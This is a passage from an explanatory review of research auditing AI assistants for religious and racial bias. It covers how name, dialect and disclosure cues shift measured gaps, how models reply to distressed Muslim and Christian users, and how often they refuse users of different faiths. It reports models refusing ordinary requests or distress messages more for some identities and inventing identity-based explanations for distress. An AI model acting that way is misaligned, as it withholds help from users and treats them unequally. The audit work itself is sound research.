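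When the researchers kept the type of cue fixed and compared Black with White users, the correlation was about 0.98. A model therefore reacted more similarly to a Black name and a White name than to a Black name and a request in a Black dialect. Part of this similarity must come from the shared form of the cue, because both names arrive in a stored note that the baseline lacks. A model may react to having any name at all, just as it may react to a placebo disclosure.

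A correlation of 0.98 does not rule out a gap between the groups. Suppose a Black name raises the recommended salary on four requests by $2,000, $0, $3,000 and $1,000, and a White name raises it by $3,000, $1,000, $4,000 and $2,000. The two lists correlate perfectly, yet the White user gets $1,000 more on every request. The researchers had to compare the average answers to find such gaps.

### When the gap changes direction

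For each model and task, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome (the share of "yes" answers or the recommended salary) for Black users by the average for White users. A ratio of 1 means parity. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios across cues.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.993–1.077 | 0.983–1.025 | 1.001–1.075 |
| Legal | 0.959–1.024 | 0.950–1.000 | 0.984–1.063 |
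| Salary | 0.999–1.018 | 0.994–1.015 | 0.920–1.006 |

On legal questions, an auditor using one cue would report that GPT-5.2 says "yes" to Black users about 4% less often than to White users, while an auditor using another cue would report that it says "yes" to them about 2% more often. The researchers found such a reversal for race in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and for gender also in eight, counting only pairs of cues whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

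Some of these reversals are tiny. For LLaMA-3.1's legal advice, the highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so the disagreement is between a 5% gap and almost no gap. With so many prompts, the confidence intervals are narrow enough for a trivial difference to be statistically significant.

The researchers also estimate that an audit with only one cue would reach a different conclusion from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They describe this as getting the direction of the gap wrong, which is probably too strong. In two of the nine combinations, five of the eight cues disagreed with the majority, which is only possible if a cue that shows no clear gap also counts as disagreeing. Even so, an auditor who used only dialect would have disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations for race.

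The choice of cue also changed the average answer, often by much more than race did. In a smaller check that repeated each request five times, GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from about $82,000 to $94,000 across the different cues and a condition with no cue. Repeated runs of the same condition varied by less than $700. In the full data, the gap between Black and White users never exceeded 1.8%, or roughly $1,600, for any cue.

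### How strongly a cue registers, and what else it carries

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The first is that the models barely pick up some cues. The researchers gave the models the same prompts and asked them to guess whether the user was Black, White or unknown. GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of users with an explicit Black label as Black. It identified 9.7% from dialect, between 8.6% and 35.6% from names, depending on the list, and under 1% from earlier conversations. OLMo2 guessed that essentially every user without an explicit label was White.

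If a cue can affect a reply only by revealing the user's group, an audit will miss most of a real bias when the assistant seldom recognises the cue. Suppose an assistant refuses Muslims 2 percentage points more often than other users whenever it recognises them as Muslims. If it recognises one in five from their names, an audit that uses names will show a gap of 0.4 points. The auditor would need about 25 times as many requests to detect that gap as to detect the full 2 points.

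The other explanation is that cues change the text in ways unrelated to identity. The earlier conversations raised the reading level of the prompt by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade. Reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations of model and task. OLMo2 is the clearest evidence that identity need not be involved. It never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to requests in dialect showed some of the largest gaps in the study, in both directions.

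GPT-5.2's guess about the user's race predicted its answers better than the race the researchers had signalled. It recommended about $1,240 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White, while the signalled race made a difference of about $240. But the researchers assigned only the cues, not the guesses, so the $1,240 difference is a correlation, and whatever led the model to guess "Black" may also have affected its answer directly. A model's answer to a direct question about race also only roughly indicates what it inferred while giving advice.

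The two explanations together show how a gap can change direction while the model's response to the group itself stays the same. In a simplified form, the gap that a cue *c* produces is

gap(*c*) = *s*(*c*) × *β* + *b*(*c*),

where *s* is the share of users whose group the model recognises, *β* is the effect of recognising it, and *b* is the effect of everything else the cue brings along. Take the same assistant, with *β* = +2 points of refusals. A plain statement of religion might have *s* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives a gap of +2. Muslim names might have *s* = 0.2 and also suggest a recent immigrant, to whom the assistant happens to be more lenient, so that *b* = −1. The gap is then 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. An audit with names would conclude that the assistant favours Muslims.

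Tonneau and colleagues restricted the models to very short answers and turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning, so these effects may be larger or smaller in an ordinary chat. They cite other work on open-ended replies that also found the choice of cue matters.

### What a Muslim name signals

The study measured only race and gender, so extending its results to religion is an inference. Still, there are good reasons to expect at least as much disagreement between religious cues. The name "Mohammed" may suggest an ethnicity as well as a religion, and in some countries a social class too. Many Christians and people with no religion share names such as Michael or Emily, so a "Christian name" may signal very little about religion. A name also may not match a person's current beliefs, since a convert to Islam may keep the name Emily and a man called Mohammed may have stopped believing.

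Tonneau and colleagues' name lists mix these signals. One list of Black names includes Abdul, Ahmad, Mohammad, Aisha and Fatima, and one list of White names includes Shlomo, Mordechai and Shmuel. Their experiment on race therefore also tested religion to a small degree. A few such names would barely change an average over a hundred, but a study of Muslim names would consist almost entirely of names that signal both race and religion.

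The comparison between Muslims and Christians may also be uneven. LLaMA-3.1 and OLMo2 predicted that nearly all users without a cue were White, so a White cue added little new information. An assistant might similarly treat American users as Christian or secular by default. A Christian name would then change nothing, and the auditor would in effect be comparing Muslim users with users who disclosed no religion.

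Names can suggest social status and birthplace as well as race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) built a test of automated decisions on hiring, loans and medical triage, using 30 invented names such as Emily Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Guadalupe Hernandez. They asked ten volunteers what each name suggested. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also read the Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and the White-coded names in none. They took people with Hispanic-coded names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings.

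The ten volunteers, whom the researchers recruited themselves, are a small and unrepresentative group, but differences this large are hard to dismiss. Morla and colleagues decided not to interpret any result for Hispanic-coded names as an effect of race. The same caution seems right for Muslim names in countries where most people associate Islam with immigration.

Morla and colleagues also showed the names to four language models, which identified the intended race every time. The models in Tonneau and colleagues' study rarely did, probably because they saw only a first name within a request about something else. An auditor who pretests names in isolation may therefore overestimate how well an assistant will recognise the intended identity in use.

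A model may also recognise an association without acting on it. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, using Chilean surnames, some of which belong mostly to the country's elite. Eight models divided 100 points among possible answers about the prestige of a person's university and the type of school they had attended. The models gave high-status answers up to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones.

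The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid whose evidence was identical but whose surnames differed. For five of the eight models, any advantage for elite names was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Results for the other three were less certain but showed no consistent advantage. The social class that a Muslim name suggests might therefore have no effect on advice, though a user's short request would lack the detailed evidence supplied for these applicants.

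In the same experiment, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants with surnames lower than identical applicants without one. The difference was 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common names and 5.8 for rare ones. If Muslim names are unusual in the text a model learned from, an audit could mistake a reaction to rarity for a reaction to Islam. Abdullah X included rare surnames with no particular status to check for this, and an audit of religion could do the same.

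Researchers who study employers have partly solved these problems by choosing Muslim and Christian applicants who share a surname and come from the same country. This keeps family origin constant, but it works only if the reader recognises which religion each first name implies.

### Names and stated religion in GPT-3

In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022), Hemmatian and Varshney directly compared Muslim names with the word "Muslim". A retrained version of GPT-3 had produced few violent stories from openings with a religious label, so they replaced the label with invented names such as Ayman Elamin.

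The table counts the stories in which the named or labelled character committed a violent crime.

| Religion | Religious label (600 stories) | Common name (480 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 5 | 18 |
| Christian | 0 | 8 |
| Hindu | 0 | 4 |

If the researchers divided the stories evenly among the religions, the rate for Muslims rose from 2.5% to about 11%. Hemmatian and Varshney suggest that retraining weakened the direct link between the word "Muslim" and violence but left an indirect one, in which a name suggests Islam and Islam suggests violence.

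This explanation does not cover why names also increased violence in stories about Christians and Hindus. A sentence in which a named man walks into a place resembles the start of a crime report. In one story, a man called Saqib Amir walked into a police station in Lahore, Pakistan, to confess to a murder. The opening had not mentioned the city or the country, so the name evidently suggested a nationality too. Still, it is hard to explain away all of the bias, because armed robbery appeared about equally often for all three religions, while bombs and terrorism appeared only in stories about Muslims.

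The difference between the cues did not hold when Hemmatian and colleagues later ran both kinds of opening on ChatGPT. Names produced violent stories at a rate similar to GPT-3's, while the label "Muslim" produced far more than before. An auditor therefore cannot assume from the GPT-3 results that names always reveal more bias than labels. All these results concern characters in stories, and a user's own name could have a different effect.

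### Dialect and religion in Bengali

In some languages, people of different religions use different everyday words. Bengali speakers share an ethnicity but not a religion, with about 71% Muslim and 28% Hindu. Muslims commonly call water "pani", while Hindus call it "jol", so an auditor could signal religion by changing a single word. *Exploring Bengali Religious Dialect Biases in Large Language Models with Evaluation Perspectives* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) examined how language models handle such differences.

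But the Bengali words that signal religion also signal nationality. About 59% of Bengali speakers are Bangladeshi and 38% Indian, and the vocabulary associated with Muslims overlaps with the vocabulary of Bangladesh. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a set of Bengali test sentences that uses dialect as a cue for nationality, with 8,834 pairs that contrast the colloquial vocabularies of Bangladesh and India. The set signals religion through explicit statements, names and words for family members.

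Nationality can affect results separately from religion. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) tested models that classify Bengali sentences as positive or negative. Of these models, 61% rated sentences with a Muslim identity more favourably and 24% favoured Hindu ones, while 50% favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26% favoured Indian ones. If an audit found better replies to requests with Muslim-associated words, the cause could be religion or nationality. Including Indian Muslims and Bangladeshi Hindus in the audit would help separate the two, provided that the auditor knows how they write.

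Dialect can also affect the quality of an answer when religion plays no part. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that ChatGPT gave lower-quality replies to users of non-standard English dialects. A user who gets a worse answer because of dialect has a legitimate complaint about language bias rather than religious bias.

Translating a request into another dialect can change its formality, its grammar and how familiar its words are to the model without changing its meaning. Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker of African American Vernacular English check all 546 translated components, and the speaker corrected two. The translations kept every number and the same typical length, but dialect still agreed least with the other cues. Some surface differences also remained, such as the use of nicknames for some cities, like "Chi-Town" for Chicago.

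Audit results can also differ between languages. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) studied texts that models wrote in South Asian languages about people of different identities. Hindu identities received higher bias scores than Muslim ones, the reverse of what earlier studies had found in English. The scores came from a list of words associated with South Asian stereotypes, including words that link Hindu women with domestic work, so the reversal may partly reflect which stereotypes the list covers. Still, it shows that an English audit with Muslim and Hindu users cannot replace a Bengali one.

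### Isolating religion or imitating real users

A stated religion avoids most of these problems. "I'm Muslim" leaves the rest of the request unchanged, can be paired with the name Emily or Fatima, and is hard for a model to miss. It may bring ethnic associations, since a model may associate being Muslim with being Arab or South Asian. But those associations are with the religion itself, and Muslim users are exposed to them whenever their religion comes up.

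Few people state their religion when they ask about a deposit or a salary, so an assistant may react to the oddity of the remark rather than to the religion. A stored note such as "User is Muslim" is less conspicuous, and a user who once asked for help with fasting might really have one. An auditor who uses such notes should probably reproduce the assistant's actual storage format, because in the OpenAI audit the same names had about twice the effect in Memory as in Custom Instructions.

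Earlier conversations are an even more natural cue. Tonneau and colleagues' models could almost never infer a user's race from them, but they would probably reveal religion more often, since people ask assistants directly about prayers and scripture. However, a conversation about Ramadan differs from one about Lent in its subject, its vocabulary and the advice the assistant has already given, any of which could influence the next reply.

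Subtracting the effect of one cue from that of another isolates a single trait only if the traits' effects add up. For example, an auditor might measure the effect of an Arab Christian name, treat it as the effect of ethnicity, and subtract it from the effect of an Arab Muslim name to isolate the effect of religion. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that effects often don't add up. They placed hints about race, gender and age in conversations that ended with a request for films. When a conversation contained hints about two of these traits, the recommendations shifted 28–38% less than the sum of the shifts from each trait alone. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure, since almost any change to a conversation alters the recommendations somewhat, and adding the two separate shifts counts this change twice.

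If religion and ethnicity combine in the same way, subtracting the effect of ethnicity will understate the effect of religion. Suppose each alone would shift a reply by 10 units, and both together would shift it by 13. Subtracting 10 for ethnicity leaves 3 for religion instead of 10.

The choice of cue therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know. A plain statement of religion, compared with a placebo disclosure, better tests whether an assistant treats people differently because they are Muslim. Names, dialects and past conversations are better for finding out whether Muslims receive worse help in practice, whatever the reason. The other traits these cues signal are part of what the auditor wants to measure here, as long as the cues resemble what Muslim users actually write and the auditor does not attribute the whole difference to religion.

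## Messages of distress from Muslim and Christian users

People who tell an AI assistant about loneliness or suicidal thoughts may also mention their identity. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to such disclosures. They added a plain statement such as "I'm Muslim." to the start of real social media posts about distress and compared the replies. The audit included a no-disclosure baseline and placebo disclosures. It covered other identities besides religion, but the appendix gives separate figures for Muslims and Christians.

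### The design

Of the 1,307 posts, 654 came from a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support one another. Another 153 came from the same collection but expressed only loneliness, with no mention of suicide or death. The remaining 500 came from a separate collection of posts about self-harm.

The researchers prepared 16 versions of every post. Nine opened with an identity they class as marginalized (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), and four with a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two opened with "I'm a student." or "I'm a teacher.", and one left the post unchanged. Six models answered every version under two sets of instructions, one of which simply asked for a kind and helpful reply. This produced about 250,000 replies.

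Goel and colleagues excluded posts that already mentioned religion or any of the other kinds of identity. If a post described a quarrel at church, adding "I'm Muslim" would make it confusing, and the version with no added sentence would still reveal a religion. The exclusion also makes it easier to judge how a model explains the writer's distress, because no remaining post links the distress to an identity, so any such link in a reply comes from the model. But the audit leaves out people whose distress does involve religion, so it cannot measure how well the models help them.

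For each post, the researchers averaged the outcome over the nine marginalized disclosures and over the four majority ones, then tested whether the two averages differed across posts. They ran 36 of these tests, covering six models, three outcomes and two collections of posts, but none compared Muslims with Christians. If no differences existed, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms, so the researchers applied the Holm correction. It ranks the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next to be below 0.05/35, and so on. The first p-value that misses its limit counts as not significant, as do all the larger ones. This keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 36 tests to 5% at most.

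The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, rated most of the outcomes and saw each post with its disclosure. A judge needs to know the disclosed identity to recognise a reply that blames it, but not to recognise a refusal. Hiding the identity when rating refusals would have been safer, because the judge in OpenAI's audit of names was misled by knowing the groups.

### Refusals and crisis resources

The models handled suicide risk similarly whichever identity the user disclosed. Refusal rates differed by at most 2 percentage points between marginalized and majority identities in all but one case. The rates at which models recognised the risk and offered crisis resources, such as the American 988 lifeline, differed by less than 2 points. Differences between models were far larger. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about half of its replies, and Gemini-3.8-Flash in at least 96%.

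The table shows the percentage of the 654 suicidal posts that each model refused under the ordinary instructions. Refusals include replies that only referred the writer elsewhere and replies so generic that they could follow almost any post.

| Model | No disclosure | Student | Teacher | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
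| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.9 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2 | 13.0 | 15.6 | 9.8 | 17.4 |

GPT-4o-mini refused writers who said they were Muslim nearly twice as often as writers who disclosed nothing. But it refused writers who said they were students just as often, so the increase probably comes from adding any personal remark.

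A placebo can also appear in the same message as the sensitive disclosure. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), users introduce themselves with a short bio that mentions a job and some hobbies, and one version ends with "I have a mental health condition." Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of that sentence. An auditor testing for religious bias could do the same, and "I'm Muslim." would seem less abrupt at the end of a bio than at the start of a message about suicide.

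For five of the six models, the refusal rates for Muslims and Christians are within about a percentage point of each other. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, refused Muslims 17.4% of the time and Christians 9.8%, a difference of about 50 posts. The standard error of this gap is about 1.9 points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent, which overstates the uncertainty. The gap is about four standard errors, and chance would rarely produce one that large, even in the most extreme of six models.

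It is less clear that religion caused the gap. Llama refused White users slightly more often than Muslims (17.6%), and its rate for Christians was the lowest of all 16 versions, so the Christian figure is the unusual one. A man named Christian might also introduce himself with "I'm Christian.", and Goel and colleagues noticed that some replies treated the word as a name. They removed those replies from their figures on how models explained distress in suicidal posts, but they don't report doing the same for refusals. A model that treats "Christian" as the writer's name might reply more personally, which could lower the refusal rate for a reason unrelated to faith. This is a guess, but an auditor could check it by repeating the test with "I'm a Christian" and "I'm a Muslim".

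Using 654 posts does not resolve this, because every Christian version used the same two-word sentence. The researchers could measure the effect of that sentence quite precisely, but not the effect of being Christian across the different ways a user might express it. Like Tonneau and colleagues' study, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that disparities depend on the cue.

### How the models explained distress

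The identities had more effect on what the models named as the cause of the distress. One writer had recently had surgery and was worried about rent and a relationship. When the post opened with "I'm White.", a model referred to the writer's "financial worries". When it opened with "I'm an immigrant.", the same model wrote "your immigration status" instead.

Goel and colleagues count a reply as distress attribution when it presumes or suggests that the writer's identity is a cause of the distress. In replies to self-harm posts, Qwen3.5-9B did this 8.9% of the time when the writer disclosed a marginalized identity and 0.2% when the writer disclosed a majority one. Gemini-3.8-Flash's rates were almost the same, at 8.7% and 0.3%. The gap was much smaller for three other models, and Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity.

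No model attributed distress to being Muslim in more than 1.6% of replies, but Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed it to being an immigrant in 34% of replies to self-harm posts. The table gives the percentages for all six models together.

| Disclosure | Suicidal posts | Lonely posts | Self-harm posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Muslim | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Christian | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
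| Student | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Teacher | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

On the suicidal posts, none of the six models had a higher attribution rate for Muslim users than for users who disclosed no identity. A rate above zero is odd when the writer has disclosed nothing, so either the judge made mistakes or the models sometimes invented an identity. Models do sometimes invent one. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), a smaller audit of 450 replies, reports that its most striking identity-related error came from a question that disclosed no identity. Whatever the cause, the no-disclosure rate is the baseline, and the Muslim and Christian rates are too close to it to show any effect of religion.

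The figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. One of the researchers checked 50 replies, confirming 24 of the 25 attributions the judge had flagged and finding none in the 25 replies it had passed. This is good evidence that the flagged cases are real, but weak evidence that the judge missed few. If it had missed an attribution in 5% of the replies it passed, a sample of 25 would still contain none about 28% of the time, and 5% is far higher than the 0.3% reported for Muslims. The contrast between Muslims and immigrants is more reliable, because it would disappear only if the judge missed many more attributions for Muslims than for immigrants.

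Goel and colleagues interpret these replies as "compassionate othering", a term from *Compassionate Othering* (Bauer, Wienke and Führer, 2024), a study of German medical students. The researchers asked 124 students to continue a story about a 22-year-old man with abdominal pain. One version said he had fled to Germany a year earlier, and the other gave no further background. When students gave a psychosomatic diagnosis, they blamed stress at work, school or university if the patient had no stated background, but always blamed the refugee's flight and its aftermath. They also wrote about the refugee with more sympathy, which is why the researchers call the othering compassionate.

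The story about the refugee contained one striking detail, which a writer would naturally use. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that giving the other patient a neutral attribute, such as a hobby, might have produced more varied stories. Goel and colleagues' students and teachers provide this kind of neutral comparison, and models rarely blamed their distress on being a student or a teacher. A habit of using whatever the first sentence mentions therefore does not fully explain the high rates for immigrants.

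The audit still cannot show how often such explanations would be wrong for real users. The researchers added the religious identities themselves, so nothing in the original posts linked religion to the distress. But a real user who begins a message about suicide with "I'm Muslim" may well mention it because it is relevant. Goel and colleagues similarly note that an unsupported explanation is not necessarily false. A model could ask whether the user's religion is relevant without assuming that it is.

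### Averages over nine identities

The researchers' main comparison averages nine marginalized identities, so it can exaggerate or hide an effect on Muslims. When suicidal posts disclosed a marginalized identity, the models attributed the distress to identity in 1.9% of replies. Immigrants accounted for about 30% of those attributions and Muslims for about 2%, so the average overstates the rate for Muslims about sixfold.

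Llama's refusals show the opposite problem, with averages hiding a gap of 7.6 percentage points between Muslims and Christians. Llama refused 13.5% of posts with a marginalized disclosure and 13.8% of those with a majority one. The gap does not appear in these averages because Muslims contribute only a ninth of the first and Christians a quarter of the second. If Llama had refused Muslims 9 points more often and everyone else as before, the marginalized average would have risen by only 1 point.

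Averaging reduces the number of tests and is reasonable when the question is whether models treat marginalized people differently in general. For a question about religion, the auditor should compare Muslims with Christians within each model, and choose that comparison before seeing the results.

### Instructions written with a clinician

The researchers, who included a clinician, developed the second set of instructions. These told each model to judge silently whether the writer was in crisis, at elevated risk or neither. If it judged that the writer was in crisis, the model had to keep its reply under about 150 words. It had to express concern, give the emergency and 988 numbers, encourage the writer to contact someone they trusted, and ask whether the writer was safe. It could not offer general advice or coping exercises.

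With these instructions, the models offered crisis resources in 93–100% of replies. The share of replies with at least one problem on a 29-item risk checklist fell from 11–61%, depending on the model, to 1–5%. Llama's refusals fell to 0.3% for Muslims and 0.2% for Christians. In replies to the suicidal posts, no model attributed a Muslim's or a Christian's distress to religion at a measurable rate.

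The instructions do not mention identity. The models probably stopped attributing distress to it because a short, scripted reply has little room for explanation. Goel and colleagues note that the models also engaged less with identity in general, so a Muslim user who would have welcomed a faith-specific resource was presumably less likely to get one. An instruction to avoid unsupported explanations might keep such resources, but nobody has tested that here.

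### When a Muslim helpline is a good suggestion

Under the ordinary instructions, the clearest difference between Muslims and Christians was in the resources models offered. Muslims received an identity-specific resource in 8.7% of replies to suicidal posts, 4.2% of replies to lonely posts and 15.5% of replies to self-harm posts. The figures for Christians were 0.1%, 0.6% and 0.7%, close to the rates for people who disclosed nothing. The judge recorded only whether a reply offered such a resource, so a helpline with a wrong number would count the same as a working one.

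Two studies of therapy give good reasons to offer Muslim users a chance to discuss their religion. Islam and Chadwick (2025), in *Therapy without faith*, interviewed 25 British Muslims who felt that a therapist had ignored or minimised their religion. One had hidden their use of prayer to cope, for fear of seeming extreme. The researchers recruited people who had had this experience, so the interviews do not show how common it is. Hassan, Lack and colleagues (2025), in an experiment described in *British Muslims' perceptions of therapy with non‐Muslim therapists*, report that British Muslims found therapy more credible after watching a video in which the therapist explicitly offered to discuss religion. The offer made no difference to how well they expected to get on with the therapist.

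Suicide attempts also appear to be more common among American Muslims. ISPU's *Suicide Attempts of Muslims Compared With Other Religious Groups in the US* cites a survey in which nearly 8% of Muslims reported ever attempting suicide, compared with 6% of Catholics, 5% of Protestants and 3.6% of Jews. This is a reason for Muslim helplines to exist and for an assistant to know about them, but not for it to think that a particular Muslim is suicidal because of anything to do with Islam.

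The suggestion can be unwelcome too. An interview participant in *Perceived barriers and pathways to religious inclusion* (Islam, 2026) warned therapists that "You can't assume everyone follows the same rules or practices". *YAQIN* (Zaraket and Mougenot, 2026) reviews research finding that some Muslim women fear word of their problems will damage their family's reputation. They might prefer a service with no connection to their community, or at least need to hear that the helpline is anonymous. Someone who has quarrelled with their family over religion may want to avoid the subject or to talk mostly about it.

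Therapists face the same uncertainty. Hassan, Wakelin and Thew (2026), in *Addressing therapist concerns about religion in cognitive behavioural therapy*, recommend asking every patient a broad question about religion, not just those whose name or appearance suggests a faith, and wording it so that the patient can easily say no. When assessing suicide risk, a therapist might say that some people have beliefs that keep them going in a crisis and ask whether this is relevant to the patient. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* found that people consider religion relevant to everyday personal questions more often than models mention it, and makes a similar recommendation for AI assistants.

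In an emergency, an assistant should not make help depend on the answer to such a question. It can give the general crisis line first, then mention a Muslim helpline for anyone who would like to talk to someone who shares their faith. The order matters because faith-specific services vary in their hours. Naseeha, a Muslim mental health helpline, advertises free, anonymous support around the clock, but Find Helpline's *Amala Muslim Youth Helpline* lists an American service open four hours a day, five days a week.

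The same offer would suit many Christians, who might want to speak to a chaplain or a Christian counsellor. Models almost never suggest a faith-specific resource to Christians, which is hard to justify if such resources are useful to Muslims in distress, although some of the gap may come from models misreading "Christian" as a name. Goel and colleagues' audit covers only single replies to English posts, and mostly American resources. An auditor would have to continue the conversation for at least one more turn to find out whether an assistant asks about faith and respects the answer.

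## Refusals: the user's religion, the assigned persona and the target group

Goel and colleagues found that refusal rates hardly differed between identities when users were in distress. Other studies report larger gaps by religion, but they don't all measure the same thing. The user may be Muslim, the user may tell the model to answer as a Muslim would, or the request may attack Muslims. People call a gap in any of these cases refusal bias.

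| Whose religion varies | What the model receives | What more refusals for Muslims would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | A request from someone who says they are Muslim | Muslim users get less of what they ask for |
| The persona's | An instruction to answer as a Muslim | Users of any faith have trouble getting a Muslim character to speak |
| The target's | A request for hostile text about Muslims | The model protects Muslims more than other groups |

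Only an experiment that varies the user's religion is a first-person audit. In the others, the person typing could be anyone.

### Early work on users' identities

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, were among the first to ask whether a chatbot's refusals depend on who is asking. They began each GPT-3.5 conversation with a short autobiography written by ChatGPT, then made a request that the model sometimes refused. The autobiographies varied the user's politics, age, gender, ethnicity and favourite American football team, but not religion.

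GPT-3.5 tended to refuse requests for political arguments that the user would probably dislike. It refused 76% of liberal users' requests for conservative arguments, compared with 44% of conservative users' requests. For liberal arguments, it refused 68% of conservatives' requests and 40% of liberals'. It also seemed to infer users' politics from other details. The more conservative a football team's real supporters were, the more closely refusals to a fan of that team resembled refusals to a declared conservative.

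A model could infer a user's politics from their religion in the same way. If it refused an evangelical user's request for a liberal argument, the cause might be the inferred politics rather than the faith. An auditor could check this by stating the user's politics as well as their religion.

Li and colleagues also compared two sets of autobiographies for the same ethnic group. Refusals of political requests were similar for both sets, but refusals of requests for dangerous or illegal information differed significantly. An audit of such requests would therefore need more than one biography per religion.

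GPT-3.5 refused users about as often whether or not they introduced themselves. It used stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" more often when refusing users who gave no introduction, and gently changed the subject more often when refusing those who did. An auditor who searched only for stock phrases would have wrongly concluded that introductions reduce refusals.

Newer models still refuse some users who supply a biography. In tests on political topics, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found refusal rates of 17.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.4% for GPT-6 Luna. These biographies gave the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, but again not religion.

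### Unlawful requests from religious and non-religious users

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) varied the user's religion in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*. They started from the judgments in real criminal cases in China and the United States. A language model rewrote the facts as a first-person account, usually of a crime the narrator was about to commit, and added a question seeking help with the crime or a false excuse for it. This produced 2,842 requests in Chinese and 2,905 in English.

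The researchers inserted a phrase such as "As a Buddhist" between the account and the question. The American users were Jewish, Muslim, Christian, Hindu, Buddhist or non-religious, and the Chinese users were Buddhist, Taoist, Muslim, Catholic, Christian or non-religious. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply gave any help. Replies that gave none counted as safe, including both flat refusals and warnings with lawful suggestions, so the study measures withheld help, not just outright refusals.

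Models were more likely to refuse unlawful help to religious users than to the non-religious user. The table shows the difference in refusal rate, in percentage points, between the five religions combined and the non-religious user.

| Setting | Model | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | GPT-4o | 5.3 | 3.3–7.3 |
| China | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 3.1–7.1 |
| United States | GPT-4o | 4.2 | 2.2–6.1 |
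| United States | o3-mini | 2.7 | 0.9–4.4 |

These gaps are small compared with the differences between models. When the American requests included no identity, the share of safe replies ranged from 25% for Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The paper's supplement also ranks the individual religions by how often models withheld help, from least to most. In the American setting, the order was non-religious, Buddhist, Hindu, Christian, Muslim and Jewish users. In the Chinese setting, it was non-religious, Taoist, Muslim, Buddhist, Catholic and Christian users. Models withheld help from Muslims more often than from Christians in the American setting but less often in the Chinese one, so the rankings don't support a general claim about how models treat Muslim users. They also don't show whether neighbouring groups differ by more than chance.

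### How certain the gap is

The American comparison covers 17,430 replies, one for each of six identities on each of 2,905 requests. Wang and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which treats all the replies as independent, but the six replies to the same request are not independent of each other.

In this case the mistake makes the test too cautious, for the same reason that pairing reduced the standard error in the worked example of refusals. If any two replies to the same request have a correlation of *ρ*, the correct standard error of the gap is √(1 − *ρ*) times the one that the chi-squared approach implies. With *ρ* = 0.6, GPT-4o's American interval would shrink from 2.2–6.1 points to about 2.9–5.4. The published intervals are therefore probably too wide, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

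The large sample does not make up for using only one label for non-religious users, though, just as it did not make up for using only "I'm Christian." in the messages of distress. A user who wrote "I don't believe in God" or "I never go to church" might get different replies.

The judge, GPT-4o, is a smaller concern. Its safety ratings matched those of human raters for 97% of the Chinese replies they checked and 99% of the American ones. But GPT-4o's instructions included the user's request, presumably with the identity in it, so it could have judged replies to one group slightly more leniently.

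Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 withheld help more often when the crime carried a longer prison sentence. Their comparison of religions pools all crimes, so it doesn't show whether the gap is the same for petty and serious offences. The gap could reverse, as it can between weak and strong résumés. The sentencing data would make it possible to check this.

### Whether "non-religious" is a neutral label

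People rarely mention that they have no religion when they ask for help with something else, so "As a non-religious person" is an unusual remark. Just before a question about a crime, it may suggest that the user feels free of some moral rule. "As a Buddhist" may suggest that the user feels bound by one, and may prompt a reply about Buddhist ethics. Either phrase could cause the gap.

A no-disclosure baseline would help to tell these apart, and Wang and colleagues collected one by sending the same requests without any identity when they compared the ten models. Their tests for religion leave this baseline out, but the published gaps and test statistics are enough to estimate the underlying rates. The table shows these estimates next to the baseline, as percentages of safe replies.

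| Setting and model | No identity | Non-religious (estimate) | Religious (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
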